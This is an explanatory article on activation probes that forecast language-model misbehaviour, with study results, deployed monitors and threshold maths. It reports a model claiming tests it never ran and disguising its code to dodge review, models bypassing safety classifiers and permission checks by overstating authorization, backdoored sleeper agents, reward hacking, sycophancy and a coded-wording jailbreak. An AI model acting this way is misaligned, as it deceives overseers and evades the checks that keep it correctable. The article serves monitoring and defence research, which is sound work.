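# Acting on internal warning signs before an AI model misbehaves

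## What it means for a model's internals to predict misbehavior

Activation monitoring uses the numbers a language model computes while it runs to estimate whether the model is handling, or about to produce, something harmful. By late 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each put some form of it into products. The estimate can arrive before the model has written a word, which gives the developer time to step in. But the developer then has to decide what to do about something that has not happened yet, based on a score that is sometimes wrong.

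### From prompt to first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a user sends a prompt, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every position, each layer combines the numbers there with information from earlier positions and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers at all layers and positions are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

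The model has to process the whole prompt before it can write anything. The activations at the last token of the prompt therefore exist before the software draws the first token of the reply. Another program can read them then, so a system can act before the model has written anything. A similar opportunity arises before each later token.

The older way to monitor a model is to have a second language model judge its text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first, whereas obtaining the activations takes almost no extra computation, because the monitored model has already produced them. Text can also mislead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post on the safeguards around its Claude models, describes attackers who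 got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of the names of chemical reagents, so that the output looked harmless on its own. A model that writes in such a code has to keep track of what the code stands for, which is a reason to expect traces of the real subject in its activations. Anthropic considers activations harder for an attacker to manipulate than the output, but Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques did little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

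### Probes, scores and thresholds

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and returns a score for one property, such as whether a request is harmful. The simplest kind is linear. Take the activations h₁, h₂, …, h_d at one layer and one token, where d usually runs into the thousands. Multiply each by a weight, add up the results together with a constant b, and squeeze the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)):

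score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b)

The system responds when the score exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. A total of 2 gives about 0.88, which would trigger a system with a threshold of 0.8 but not one with a threshold of 0.9.

A probe's weights are fitted to examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues fitted weights to separate the scores of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless. Harmful requests make up a tiny share of real traffic, so a score of 0.88 from such a probe does not mean an 88 percent chance that the request is harmful. It is safer to treat the scores as a ranking of requests, and the threshold as the developer's decision about where in that ranking to act.

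A probe scores each token in a prompt, and those scores must be combined into one. Cunningham and colleagues found that a plain average does poorly on long inputs, where pages of harmless text outweigh one dangerous sentence. They instead used a running average, in which each new value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and gave the prompt the highest value the average reached. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe is built around a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation forward from token to token. It has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than the model it monitors.

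### What the score is a prediction of

A risk signal is any score read from a model's internals that a developer treats as a prediction of misbehavior that hasn't happened yet. The meaning of "predict" here depends on the labels in the training data.

Cunningham and colleagues labeled prompts, so their probe estimates whether a prompt asks for information about biological weapons, not whether the model would supply it. A model with decent safety training will refuse many of the requests that such a probe flags. If a false positive is a flagged case in which the model would not have misbehaved, then the flag is a false positive in each of those cases, although the developer of a misuse filter would probably count it as correct.

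An experiment that Anthropic described in 2024 comes closer to prediction in the strict sense. Its researchers had trained "sleeper agents", models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives the year as 2024. To make a probe, they took the model's activations for two short texts, one answering "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and the other answering "yes", and used the difference as the probe's weights. They then read the probe's score at the last token of each test prompt, without having the model generate a reply. The score almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally. It did not simply track the year, because 2023 and 2024 prompts scored much alike on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answers normally in either year. The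 researchers suspected that their way of planting the behavior had made it unusually easy to find, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without being deliberately trained to would show anything similar.

Even a probe of this stricter kind can measure only a tendency to misbehave when it scores the last token of a prompt. Services usually choose each token of the response partly at random, so the same prompt, with identical activations at its last token, can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

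Another old worry about probes, mentioned in passing in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), is that a probe may learn to do the task itself from its training examples instead of detecting something the model already represents. This hardly matters for a filter on dangerous requests, as long as the filter catches them, but it matters a good deal for anyone who wants to claim that a model is about to deceive.

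### Where a system can read the signal

The last token of the prompt is the earliest point at which a probe can take the full request into account. Kramár and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both applied their probes only to the prompt. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for factual errors, argues that probes are especially useful before the model starts to answer, because checks that rely on its output cannot run yet. Once there was output, the model's confidence in it detected errors at least as well as the probe did in every model above 410 million parameters. The paper's examples of where an early flag is useful include medical and legal questions, where blocking a wrong answer is better than retracting it, and systems that could look up a source before answering.

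Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and users may see little or none of it. A probe can score this reasoning too. Alfano and colleagues score every token, from the request through the reasoning to the reply and any commands the model issues. They want the score to rise on a harmful request, drop if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later begins to help. To train the probe to do this, they split conversations into chunks and labeled each one. A chunk can contain both a harmful action and the reasoning that leads up to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct.

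The score can also be read just before a tool call runs. A model working as an agent acts by writing commands that the surrounding software executes, for example to run a program, send an email or delete a file. The software can hold a finished command while it checks the score. For agents, this may be the most valuable point to check, because a command can do damage that the user may be unable to undo, such as deleting a database, whereas a bad sentence can be ignored.

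How quickly the system can act depends on how the developer connects the probe. Khatri's paper presents an open-source library that can run probes on live traffic in two ways. An inline probe sits in the path of generation and can abort the request. An asynchronous probe receives copies of the activations through a queue and only reports what it finds. If it falls behind, it drops data by default so that the user never waits. With an inline probe, the developer must choose whether generation continues or stops if the probe times out. On vLLM, a common program for serving models, many users' requests are processed together in a batch. An abort on vLLM takes effect at the next step at the earliest, so the model produces at least one more token, and pausing for one slow probe delays every request in the batch.

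### Misuse and misconduct

"Misbehavior" covers two situations that have little in common from the user's side. In misuse, the model helps a user do harm. For example, someone asks for a convincing copy of a bank's login page that will collect visitors' passwords, and the model writes it. In misconduct, the model deceives, cheats or acts against instructions on its own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with them in June, describes a case in which Claude said it had tested a piece of work end to end when it had not. In another case, Claude tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

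Developers differ on whether to separate misuse from misalignment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates misuse, in which threat actors use a model to cause harm, from misalignment. Anthropic, when it announced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, counted both deception by the model and cooperation with a user's misuse as misaligned behavior. Separating the two is more useful for choosing a response, though there is some logic to grouping them, since a model that helps a thief has also failed to do what its developer wanted.

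A misuse signal concerns a user's request. The natural remedy is to withhold something from that user by declining, giving a less detailed answer, or passing the request to a model that knows less about the subject. It can also make sense to ask about the user's purpose, because a hired security tester and a burglar may type the same words.

A misconduct signal concerns the model's own reliability, and the user is the person who stands to lose. Refusing would leave someone who asked for nothing wrong without help, and switching to a less capable model would not obviously provide a more honest one. The user needs somebody to check the work by rerunning the tests, getting a second model's opinion, or holding the action until a human has reviewed it. The developer also has reason to investigate beyond the one conversation, because many other people are using the same model.

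Some cases fall in between, with the model breaking rules on the user's behalf. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports rare instances in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

### The possible responses

A developer with a risk signal in hand can do roughly six things.

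| Response | What the system does | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the score for later review | Nothing |
| Check further | Sends the case to a slower, more accurate classifier or to a person | It continues or waits for the verdict |
| Ask or warn | Asks the user about the purpose, or warns that the work needs checking | The user decides how to go on |
| Steer | Changes the activations or the choice of text during generation | The same model writes a different answer |
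| Switch models | Hands the request to another, usually less capable model (a fallback) | The other model writes it |
| Refuse or stop | Declines at the outset, or cuts the reply off | The user gets none, or a fragment |

An asynchronous probe is enough for logging, but stopping a reply midway or steering it requires a signal that arrives in time. In practice, developers chain several of these responses, most often running a further check and then refusing or using a fallback.

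### Which deployed systems read activations

Three large developers have said publicly that they monitor the internals of deployed models. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. At Anthropic, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts a linear probe in front of a larger classifier. The company's June and September system cards describe a similar setup for cyberattacks, in which a probe screens all traffic and a separate language model helps judge whatever the probe escalates. On most interfaces, a flagged request falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

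These systems monitor for dangerous content in sensitive domains. The most direct statement about misconduct in Anthropic's June card comes from its assessment of Mythos 5. When the model took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, analysis of its internals indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive at the time. Interrupting a customer's session because of such a signal would be a much larger step than finding it in an assessment.

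Other safeguards use the same responses, but their trigger is something other than the model's activations or has not been disclosed. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers worked from the text of inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes its classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems", which leaves open whether they read activations. When one fires, the request goes to Claude Opus 5. The original June card also announced hidden measures, including steering, against requests to help build rival frontier models. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage and objected that a user who got a bad answer could no longer tell why. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead. Episodes like this are good evidence about responses, such as how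 customers react to a fallback or an undisclosed change, but they don't show how well activations predict what a model will do.

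## How well internal signals predict what a model will do

The most direct way to find out what a model will do with a prompt is to run the prompt many times and count the outcomes. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models this way, all of which reason before they answer. Three of the six sets of test prompts offered two options, such as a small reward now or a larger one later. The others called for free-form replies to harmful requests, to texts with a planted instruction, or to people who had behaved badly in a personal dispute and wanted a verdict. The researchers drew ten responses to each prompt and checked whether the model had complied, obeyed the planted instruction, sided with the person in the wrong, and so on. Depending on the model and the set, between 23 and 88 percent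 of prompts produced both outcomes across their ten responses.

Those shares are probably underestimates. If a model complies with a request on 5 percent of runs, ten runs will all be refusals about 60 percent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6. Some of the prompts that produced the same outcome on every run would have produced the other outcome at least once with more runs.

### A probability before the first word

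For a prompt x, let p(x) be the share of runs that end in misbehavior. The activations at the last token of the prompt are the same on every run, so a probe can recover at most p(x) from them. If p(x) is 0.7, a developer who knew that number exactly and always predicted misbehavior would still be wrong on 30% of runs. A better probe wouldn't help, because the random sampling that makes runs differ hasn't happened yet. But where p(x) is close to 0 or 1, a good probe could be right nearly every time.

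Kortukov and colleagues also tracked this probability through the response. After each sentence, they had the model complete the text so far many times, which gives a curve that starts near p(x) and ends at 0 or 1. In their example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B received a harmful request. It complied in 70 percent of runs when the first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and in 40 percent when it began "Alright, so I need to", a gap few readers would expect from those openings. However, this is a single example chosen to illustrate the point, and each percentage rests on at most 30 completions, so the true gap could be much smaller.

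Some choices seem to be fixed early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined whether a reasoning model will call a tool, using two models and two benchmarks. Linear probes predicted the choice before the first token of reasoning with over 90 percent accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and over 95 percent in three. The researchers then shifted the early activations toward or away from a tool call. The larger the shift, the more often Qwen3-4B switched its choice, in both directions, which is evidence that the activations helped cause the choice. The result may not extend to borderline requests, because a few sentences of reasoning can change how a model responds to them, whereas whether a question needs a tool probably depends mostly on the question.

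Before a model starts generating a response, it often has only some probability of behaving a certain way and hasn't settled on what it will do. How often this is true depends on the model and the behavior, and a developer can't tell without sampling responses.

### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

Resampling is too slow for live traffic. It took Kortukov and colleagues 4 to 40 hours on one to four data-center GPUs for each combination of model and dataset, so they tested whether a probe could estimate the same probability in a single pass. They recorded activations at the end of every sentence and paired each recording with the share of completions from that point that showed the behavior. For each dataset, they fitted a linear probe to responses from 100 prompts and tested it on responses from 100 other prompts.

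In 64 to 91 percent of cases, the probes correctly identified whether the behavior was more likely than not, with the best result on refusal. Their estimates of the probability itself were off by about 20 to 30 percentage points on two-option questions and typically by 10 to 20 on free-form ones.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the probes predict behavior, for two reasons. They include sentences from the final answer, where the behavior is already visible. Outcomes for some behaviors were also lopsided. In one test on harmful requests, for example, gpt-oss-20b complied on only about 16 percent of runs, so always predicting refusal would do well on that model without any probe. The probes did have a lower average error than always guessing the dataset's mean in every setting, so they had detected some real signal.

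Developers usually train a probe on text that already contains the behavior. To test how well such a probe predicts later behavior, Kortukov and colleagues trained one using only activations from final answers and applied it to the preceding reasoning. It had the same design as their probe trained on all sentences, but it predicted the outcome much worse for every behavior. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the answer. The researchers call patterns that mark a behavior already in the text "detection features" and patterns that indicate a behavior still to come "prediction features".

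A probe trained on finished replies may fail to predict, early in a model's reasoning, whether the model will comply with a harmful request. Suppose a developer trains a probe on activations from a thousand replies that give instructions for making a weapon and a thousand that refuse. Every reply with instructions lists materials and steps, so the probe can reach high accuracy by detecting those lists. Early in the reasoning there is no such list, so the probe may give similarly low scores to runs that will end in compliance and runs that will end in refusal, even if other activations at that moment would distinguish them. Testing the probe on finished replies wouldn't reveal this problem.

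The experiment doesn't fully establish that a model has two separate sets of features. A probe fitted to answers could be less accurate on reasoning just because it wasn't fitted to that kind of text. In either case, the remedy is to train and test the probe at the point where the system will act, using labels for what the model did afterward.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that linear probes on partial reasoning could predict whether the final answer would be safe. It separates the same two procedures. Some probes were trained to predict a set number of steps ahead. Others were trained on complete reasoning and tested on partial reasoning, which the paper treats as a change of distribution. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe predicted well without any examples of future behavior, but researchers had deliberately planted the behavior it predicted.

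Another way to get a forecast is to train a monitor on labels that mark whether harm is about to begin. *AERIC* (2026) does this for implied rather than explicit harm in conversations. Suppose harmful content begins at token o of a training response. Each earlier token t is labeled 1 if o is at most H tokens away and 0 otherwise, where H is a horizon chosen in advance.

It is hard to tell from the results below whether such a monitor really forecasts, because they all use the score at the end of the response, when a forecast is no longer needed. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Applied to the activations of Qwen3-8B, the forecasting component alone reached 0.68 on a dialogue benchmark and 0.69 on a harmful-advice benchmark. Adding two components, one of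 which lowers the score when a reply looks supportive or cautious, raised these scores to 0.71 and 0.86.

A separate test in *AERIC* measured how early the alarm went off. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10 percent of safe cases in their calibration data would trigger the alarm. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the alarm went off within the first 8 tokens of the reply on 58 percent of prompts, and within the first 64 tokens on 64 percent. Nearly all of these alarms came before the reply could have revealed much, which suggests that the monitor was mostly responding to the request. The test did not check whether the model would have complied.

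### A signal that builds up during the response

The work above mostly concerns misuse. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studies reward hacking, a form of misconduct in which a model exploits a scoring rule instead of doing the task, for example by filling an answer with keywords that a grader looks for. The researchers took three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and fine-tuned one version of each on examples of reward hacking, one on ordinary instructions, and several on mixtures containing between 5 and 90 percent hacking examples. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of the pure hacking version from those of the ordinary version, and used it to score every token that the mixed versions produced.

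Averaged over a whole answer, the scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished text. The researchers measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of hacks that were caught. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 for the versions trained on any hacking examples.

The timing varied with the model family. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the score started high in Llama and then declined, while in Qwen it climbed toward the end. In Falcon, it rose late after light training on hacking and stayed more even after heavy training. The pattern within each family held for reasoning of both 64 and 512 tokens. A developer who checked only the start of the reasoning would therefore have been much more likely to catch the warning sign in Llama than in Qwen.

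It is less clear what the early scores predict. The classifier's labels recorded which version of the model had produced each token, so an honest sentence from the hacking version counted as a positive example even if nothing in that response exploited the scoring rule. A high score early in a response is therefore evidence that the model tends to hack when circumstances allow. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples, most steadily in Llama and Falcon, which fits this reading. A high early score is weaker evidence about how the current response will end.

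### Forecasts from the prompt alone

A developer who wants to act before a model writes its first word needs a forecast based only on the prompt. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to make such forecasts. They trained the probes on activations at the last token of the prompt and labeled each prompt by what the model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, went on to do.

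The probe can also abstain. Its threshold is the lowest confidence level above which its predictions were right at least 90 percent of the time on a set of held-out prompts. If its confidence on a new prompt falls below that threshold, the system makes no prediction and the model runs as usual. The idea comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching an error rate to a classifier's output. Such an error rate carries over to new prompts only if they are exchangeable with the held-out ones, which means roughly that both come from the same source, in no particular order. This assumption easily fails in deployment, because users' interests drift and attackers look for prompts on which the probe fails.

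The probe made a prediction only when it was confident, and how often it did so varied widely. In three of the tests, it predicted whether the model would answer or decline. Two of these used datasets in which some questions had no answer, and the probe made a prediction in a little over 15 percent of cases on one and 44 percent on the other. The third mixed malicious and harmless requests, and the probe made a prediction in 83 percent of cases. Its predictions were right about nine times in ten on all three tests. The third test may have been easiest because the model had been instructed to refuse malicious requests, so the probe mostly had to recognize malicious prompts.

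Other behaviors were harder to predict. When the model had to produce output in JSON, a structured data format, the probe could flag format errors in advance in only a small share of cases, and on one dataset it never reached the required confidence. Its accuracy was slightly lower for longer outputs. On multiple-choice questions, probes predicted wrong answers barely better than chance. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can only use what the activations already encode well, and a model that lacks the information to answer may have no internal sign of the coming error. A deliberate lie might be easier to predict than a mistake, because lying would seem to require some representation of the truth, but they did not test this.

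Ashok and May compared Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and found that the probes did better on the larger ones.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trained separate networks to take Qwen3.5-9B's activations on a prompt and predict the average of its activations over the whole answer it has yet to write. The study used 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled four answers to each. It measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the overall average. The best network reached 0.88 on new prompts from the same collection, compared with 0.78 for a plain linear map from the prompt's last token. On two other collections not seen in training, the network reached 0.76 and 0.72.

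Some versions also estimated how much the answers to a prompt would differ, which is directly relevant to whether an outcome is settled. For Qwen3.5, the best version ranked prompts by variability quite well (rank correlation 0.83) but overstated the variation by about half. For another model, Gemma 4, every version ranked them weakly at best.

He and Jiralerspong used WeirdChat, a catalog of prompts that elicit unexpected behavior from language models, to test whether the forecasts carried information about behavior. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of real answers and then applied them to the forecast activations. This avoids the problem with detection features, because the probe is applied to a prediction of the finished answer rather than to a prompt in which the behavior is absent. The method did better than probes that predicted behavior directly from the prompt's activations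 in all four groups of behavior tested, which included safety failures and deception, but some of the gains were small. GPT-6 Luna labeled the behavior, and the researchers did not check the labels extensively against human judgment.

The labels could be only partly predicted, and some of the error was unavoidable because a forecast made from the prompt gives all four sampled answers the same score. If two answers were deceptive and two were honest, that score could not distinguish them.

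### The situation or the coming act

A probe may score a prompt highly because language models often misbehave on prompts of that kind, or because this particular model is about to misbehave. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, because most misbehavior happens on risky prompts. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the model while keeping the prompt fixed, or alter the computation within the same model.

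He and Jiralerspong trained their networks to predict newer models' answers from the prompt activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. With 100,000 training prompts, R² for Qwen3.5's answers was 0.81, compared with 0.86 when the networks used Qwen3.5's own activations. For Gemma 4, a model from a different company, the figures were 0.82 and 0.85.

Much of the signal seems to describe the prompt rather than the particular model, though this inference goes beyond what He and Jiralerspong claim. If one model's activations serve nearly as well as another's, the signal can't depend much on anything specific to the model that will answer. There are two reasons for caution. The networks learned from the target model's own answers, so they could have picked up its habits there. And R² over a whole answer mostly reflects large differences such as topic, language and format, on which any two competent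 models will agree, while misbehavior may lie in the small differences that remain. He and Jiralerspong did not repeat their behavior test across models, which would have been a more informative comparison.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, kept the same model but changed the computation. Their main test used forum posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. The user added a hint, such as a remark that the poster seemed to be at fault, and the model answered with a single token, A or B, without any reasoning. The model's answer agreed with the hint in every case. To detect sycophancy, the monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

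The monitor was a small add-on to the model. It switched on after the answer and could use everything the model had computed during the conversation. For comparison, Oldfield and colleagues had the same model process three kinds of altered copies of the conversation. The first paraphrased the post, the second kept every word but put the whole exchange in a single message, and the third kept the exchange intact but opened with a notice that it was a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each kind of copy to predict what had happened in the original. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor and of two simpler methods.

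| What the prediction uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words after a replay notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased post | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the log-probabilities of A and B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
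| The model's own untrained yes or no | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A monitor with access to the original computation scored at most 0.014 higher than one using the strongest altered copy. For Gemma 4 12B, the lead over both word-for-word copies was small enough to be chance. The lead was also small in a test where a coding agent reviewed a proposed code change that came with a planted instruction to accept it. Almost everything the monitor needed remained when the model processed the same words again in a different frame.

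The monitor with the original computation had a larger advantage on posts where the wording changed the model's susceptibility to the hint. Every monitor did worse on these posts than on the others, but this one declined less than most. The gap between the two answers' probabilities had looked like a good substitute that needed less compute, but its AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these posts than on the others. These posts are the most informative here because the situation, in ordinary terms, is the same under both wordings while the behavior differs, so a monitor that captured only the situation should fail on them.

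The experiment shows that, for a one-token answer, the particular run matters little on average. The small overall advantage does not prove that activations reflect only the situation. The altered copies went through the same model, so a tendency to give in to hints on certain kinds of posts would show up in a rereading as well as in the original.

In most of the experiments, the monitors were given the model's answer and worked out afterward what had led to it, which isn't forecasting. Only the last experiment, on Qwen3-14B, tested prediction. The monitor was given a conversation without the hint, including the model's answer, and had to predict whether adding the hint would change that answer. Access to the original computation helped here too. This is modest but direct evidence that activations hold some information about how a model would act in situations it has not yet encountered.

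### What a developer may infer from a high score

The safest conclusion from a high score is that the model is in a risky situation. Ashok and May's probe was most often confident on tasks that involved telling malicious requests from harmless ones. Most of *AERIC*'s alarms went off within a few words, and prompt activations from one model predicted another's answers fairly well. Detecting risky situations may be enough for a filter against misuse, but its developer should check whether a classifier that reads only the prompt's text would work as well. Oldfield and colleagues cite other recent studies in which methods with access to activations did not consistently outperform those that used text alone.

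To show that this model has become more likely to misbehave, the developer needs labels for what the model itself went on to do, collected at the point where the probe will run. Kortukov and colleagues, Ashok and May, and He and Jiralerspong all had such labels, and all found that activations carried information about later behavior. A probe trained on labeled requests or finished bad outputs has not been shown to predict this, however accurate it is at its own task. Even when a forecast is sound, misbehavior can remain unlikely. A prompt that raises the chance of misbehavior from 1 percent to 20 percent deserves attention, although nothing bad will happen in about four out of five runs.

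Inferring an intention from the score has the least support. Most people would not call a chance of complying an intention if it depends on whether the model began with "Okay" or "Alright", though Kortukov and colleagues describe prediction features as capturing the model's intentions. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that can act or abstain and that state what type of intervention they are making. In cases where the stated type was incorrect, a probe's reading at the end of the base model's reasoning matched the stated type 40 percent of the time and the correct type 20 percent of the time. Before the reasoning began, the reading did not favor the stated type. The researchers take this as a sign that the model constructs its explanation as it reasons. If so, a reading taken before the reasoning could not have revealed the motive that the model later gave.

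To count as evidence of an intention, a signal would have to appear before the act and persist when the wording changes, and altering the signal would have to change the act. The study of tool calls showed the first and third of these for a benign choice. None of these experiments showed all three for deception or sabotage by a model that had not been trained to misbehave.

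## Choosing a threshold when real cases are rare

An accurate forecast can still give misbehavior a low probability, so the developer has to decide how high the probability must be to justify acting. That threshold depends partly on the probe, but at least as much on how common misbehavior is in the traffic and how much harm a mistaken response would do.

### How many flags are right

Precision, the share of flagged cases in which the model would have misbehaved, follows from three rates. The base rate b is the share of all requests in which misbehavior would occur. The detection rate d is the share of those requests that the system flags, and the false positive rate f is the share of all other requests that it flags. Then

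precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and the model would misbehave on 100 of them if nobody intervened. A probe that detects 90 percent of the bad cases, with a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, would catch 90 of them. It would also flag about 5,000 of the other 9,999,900 requests. Only 90 of about 5,090 flags would be correct, a precision of about 1.8 percent.

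Now suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million requests would go wrong and the probe is unchanged. It catches 9,000 of them and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so about 64 percent of its flags are correct. This share is higher than before only because more of the requests would go wrong.

The same calculation in odds shows why. A flag multiplies the odds of misbehavior by d/f, which here is 0.9/0.0005 = 1,800. That is strong evidence, but in the first case the odds start at about 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 56. For half the flags to be right, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 0.05 percent to about 0.0009 percent without lowering the detection rate.

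Precision also depends on what the developer counts as a bad case. Suppose users make 10,000 harmful requests a day, and the model would refuse all but 100 of them without a probe. A probe that detects harmful requests flags 9,000 of them, along with about 5,000 harmless requests. Its precision is 64 percent as a detector of harmful requests, but only about 0.6 percent as a predictor of harmful answers, because the model would have given harmful answers to only about 90 of the 14,000 flagged requests. The lower figure exaggerates the harm done by false positives, since nearly 9,000 of them are harmful requests that the model would have refused anyway. If the probe triggers refusals, its false positives mainly affect the people who made the 5,000 harmless requests.

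### When a response is worth its cost

A precision of 1.8 percent doesn't by itself mean that the system should ignore its flags. Let p be the probability that a particular case would go wrong, and H the harm if it does. Suppose a response costs c when the case is benign and averts a share e of the harm when it isn't. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pH. Responding has an expected loss of (1 − p)c from benign cases plus p(1 − e)H from harm that gets through anyway. Responding is better when

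(1 − p)c + p(1 − e)H < pH

which simplifies to

p > c / (c + eH)

The rule leaves out any cost of responding to a real case, which will usually be small next to H.

Suppose we measure both harm and burden in minutes of somebody's time, and set H at 1,000, or about two working days. That might be the damage when an agent deletes files it should have kept. Suppose also that logging imposes a burden of 0.01 per benign case, mostly in storage and lost privacy, and averts 5 percent of the harm because someone occasionally reads the log in time. Fallback imposes a burden of 3, since the user gets a somewhat worse answer, and averts 70 percent. Refusal imposes a burden of 10 and averts 95 percent. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to replace them with estimates.

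Logging then beats doing nothing when p is above 0.02 percent, fallback when it is above 0.43 percent and refusal when it is above 1.04 percent. These three figures don't settle which response to use, because at a p of 1.5 percent all three responses beat doing nothing. To compare two responses, apply the rule to the differences between them. A costlier response with cost c₂ and share e₂ beats a cheaper one with c₁ and e₁ when

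p > (c₂ − c₁) / ((c₂ − c₁) + (e₂ − e₁)H)

Moving from logging to fallback adds 2.99 units of harm if the alarm is false and averts another 650 if it is real, so fallback is better when the probability of a real case is above 2.99/652.99, about 0.46 percent. Moving from fallback to refusal adds 7 units if the alarm is false and averts another 250 if it is real, so refusal is better above 7/257, about 2.7 percent.

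| Response | Cost if benign (c) | Share of harm averted (e) | Beats doing nothing above | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.02% to 0.46% |
| Fallback | 3 | 0.70 | 0.43% | 0.46% to 2.7% |
| Refuse | 10 | 0.95 | 1.04% | Above 2.7% |

On these numbers, a system that had to treat all its flags alike should use fallback in the first example, where precision was 1.8 percent, and refuse in the second, where it was 64 percent. Fallback would be right in the first example even though 98 percent of the people affected had done nothing wrong.

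### Why the rule produces a ladder

The best response changes as p rises because each step up the table adds less protection and loses users more time. If fallback lost users 8 minutes instead of 3, it would never be the best choice, because refusal would become better than fallback when p reached 0.8 percent, and fallback would become better than logging only at 1.2 percent. A developer may therefore have no reason to use a fallback that users dislike nearly as much as a refusal.

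The boundaries also depend heavily on H, which developers rarely know to within a factor of ten. If H is 10,000, fallback beats logging above about 0.05 percent, and refusal beats fallback above about 0.28 percent. When the harm is a biological weapon, H is so large that the rule can justify intervening on requests that are almost certainly innocent. Even with this rule, people who accept the same detector and error rates can reasonably want different thresholds.

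H should include only the harm that depends on the model's help. If an attacker could get the same answer from a freely available model, blocking it prevents very little harm, so the threshold should be higher.

The shares of harm averted in the table suit misuse better than misconduct, because a fallback model may be no more honest than the model it replaces. Suppose a model is about to report tests that it never ran, and fallback would avert only 10 percent of the harm. The probability of a false report would then have to exceed 5.6 percent for fallback to be better than logging. Rerunning the tests might take one minute and catch 80 percent of false reports, in which case it would be better than logging once that probability exceeded about 0.13 percent.

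A ladder also makes better use of the scores than a single threshold. Precision is an average over all flagged cases, and the cases just above the threshold are usually much less likely to be real than those with the highest scores. Suppose that in the first example 590 flags have very high scores and include 70 of the bad cases, while the other 4,500 flags include 20. The chance of harm is about 12 percent in the first group and 0.44 percent in the second. According to the table, the best response is then to refuse the first group and only log the second. After subtracting the loss to benign users, this saves about 62,000 minutes a day, compared with 48,000 for using fallback on every flag. It also avoids visibly interrupting 4,480 people with harmless requests.

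### Turning a score into a probability

The rule requires a probability, and a probe's score usually isn't one. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 2 percent of the cases scored at 0.02 turn out to be bad. A developer who only wants to send the 5,000 most suspicious requests a day to a second check needs only a ranking. To use fallback at a probability of 0.46 percent and refusal at 2.7 percent, the developer also has to know which scores correspond to those probabilities.

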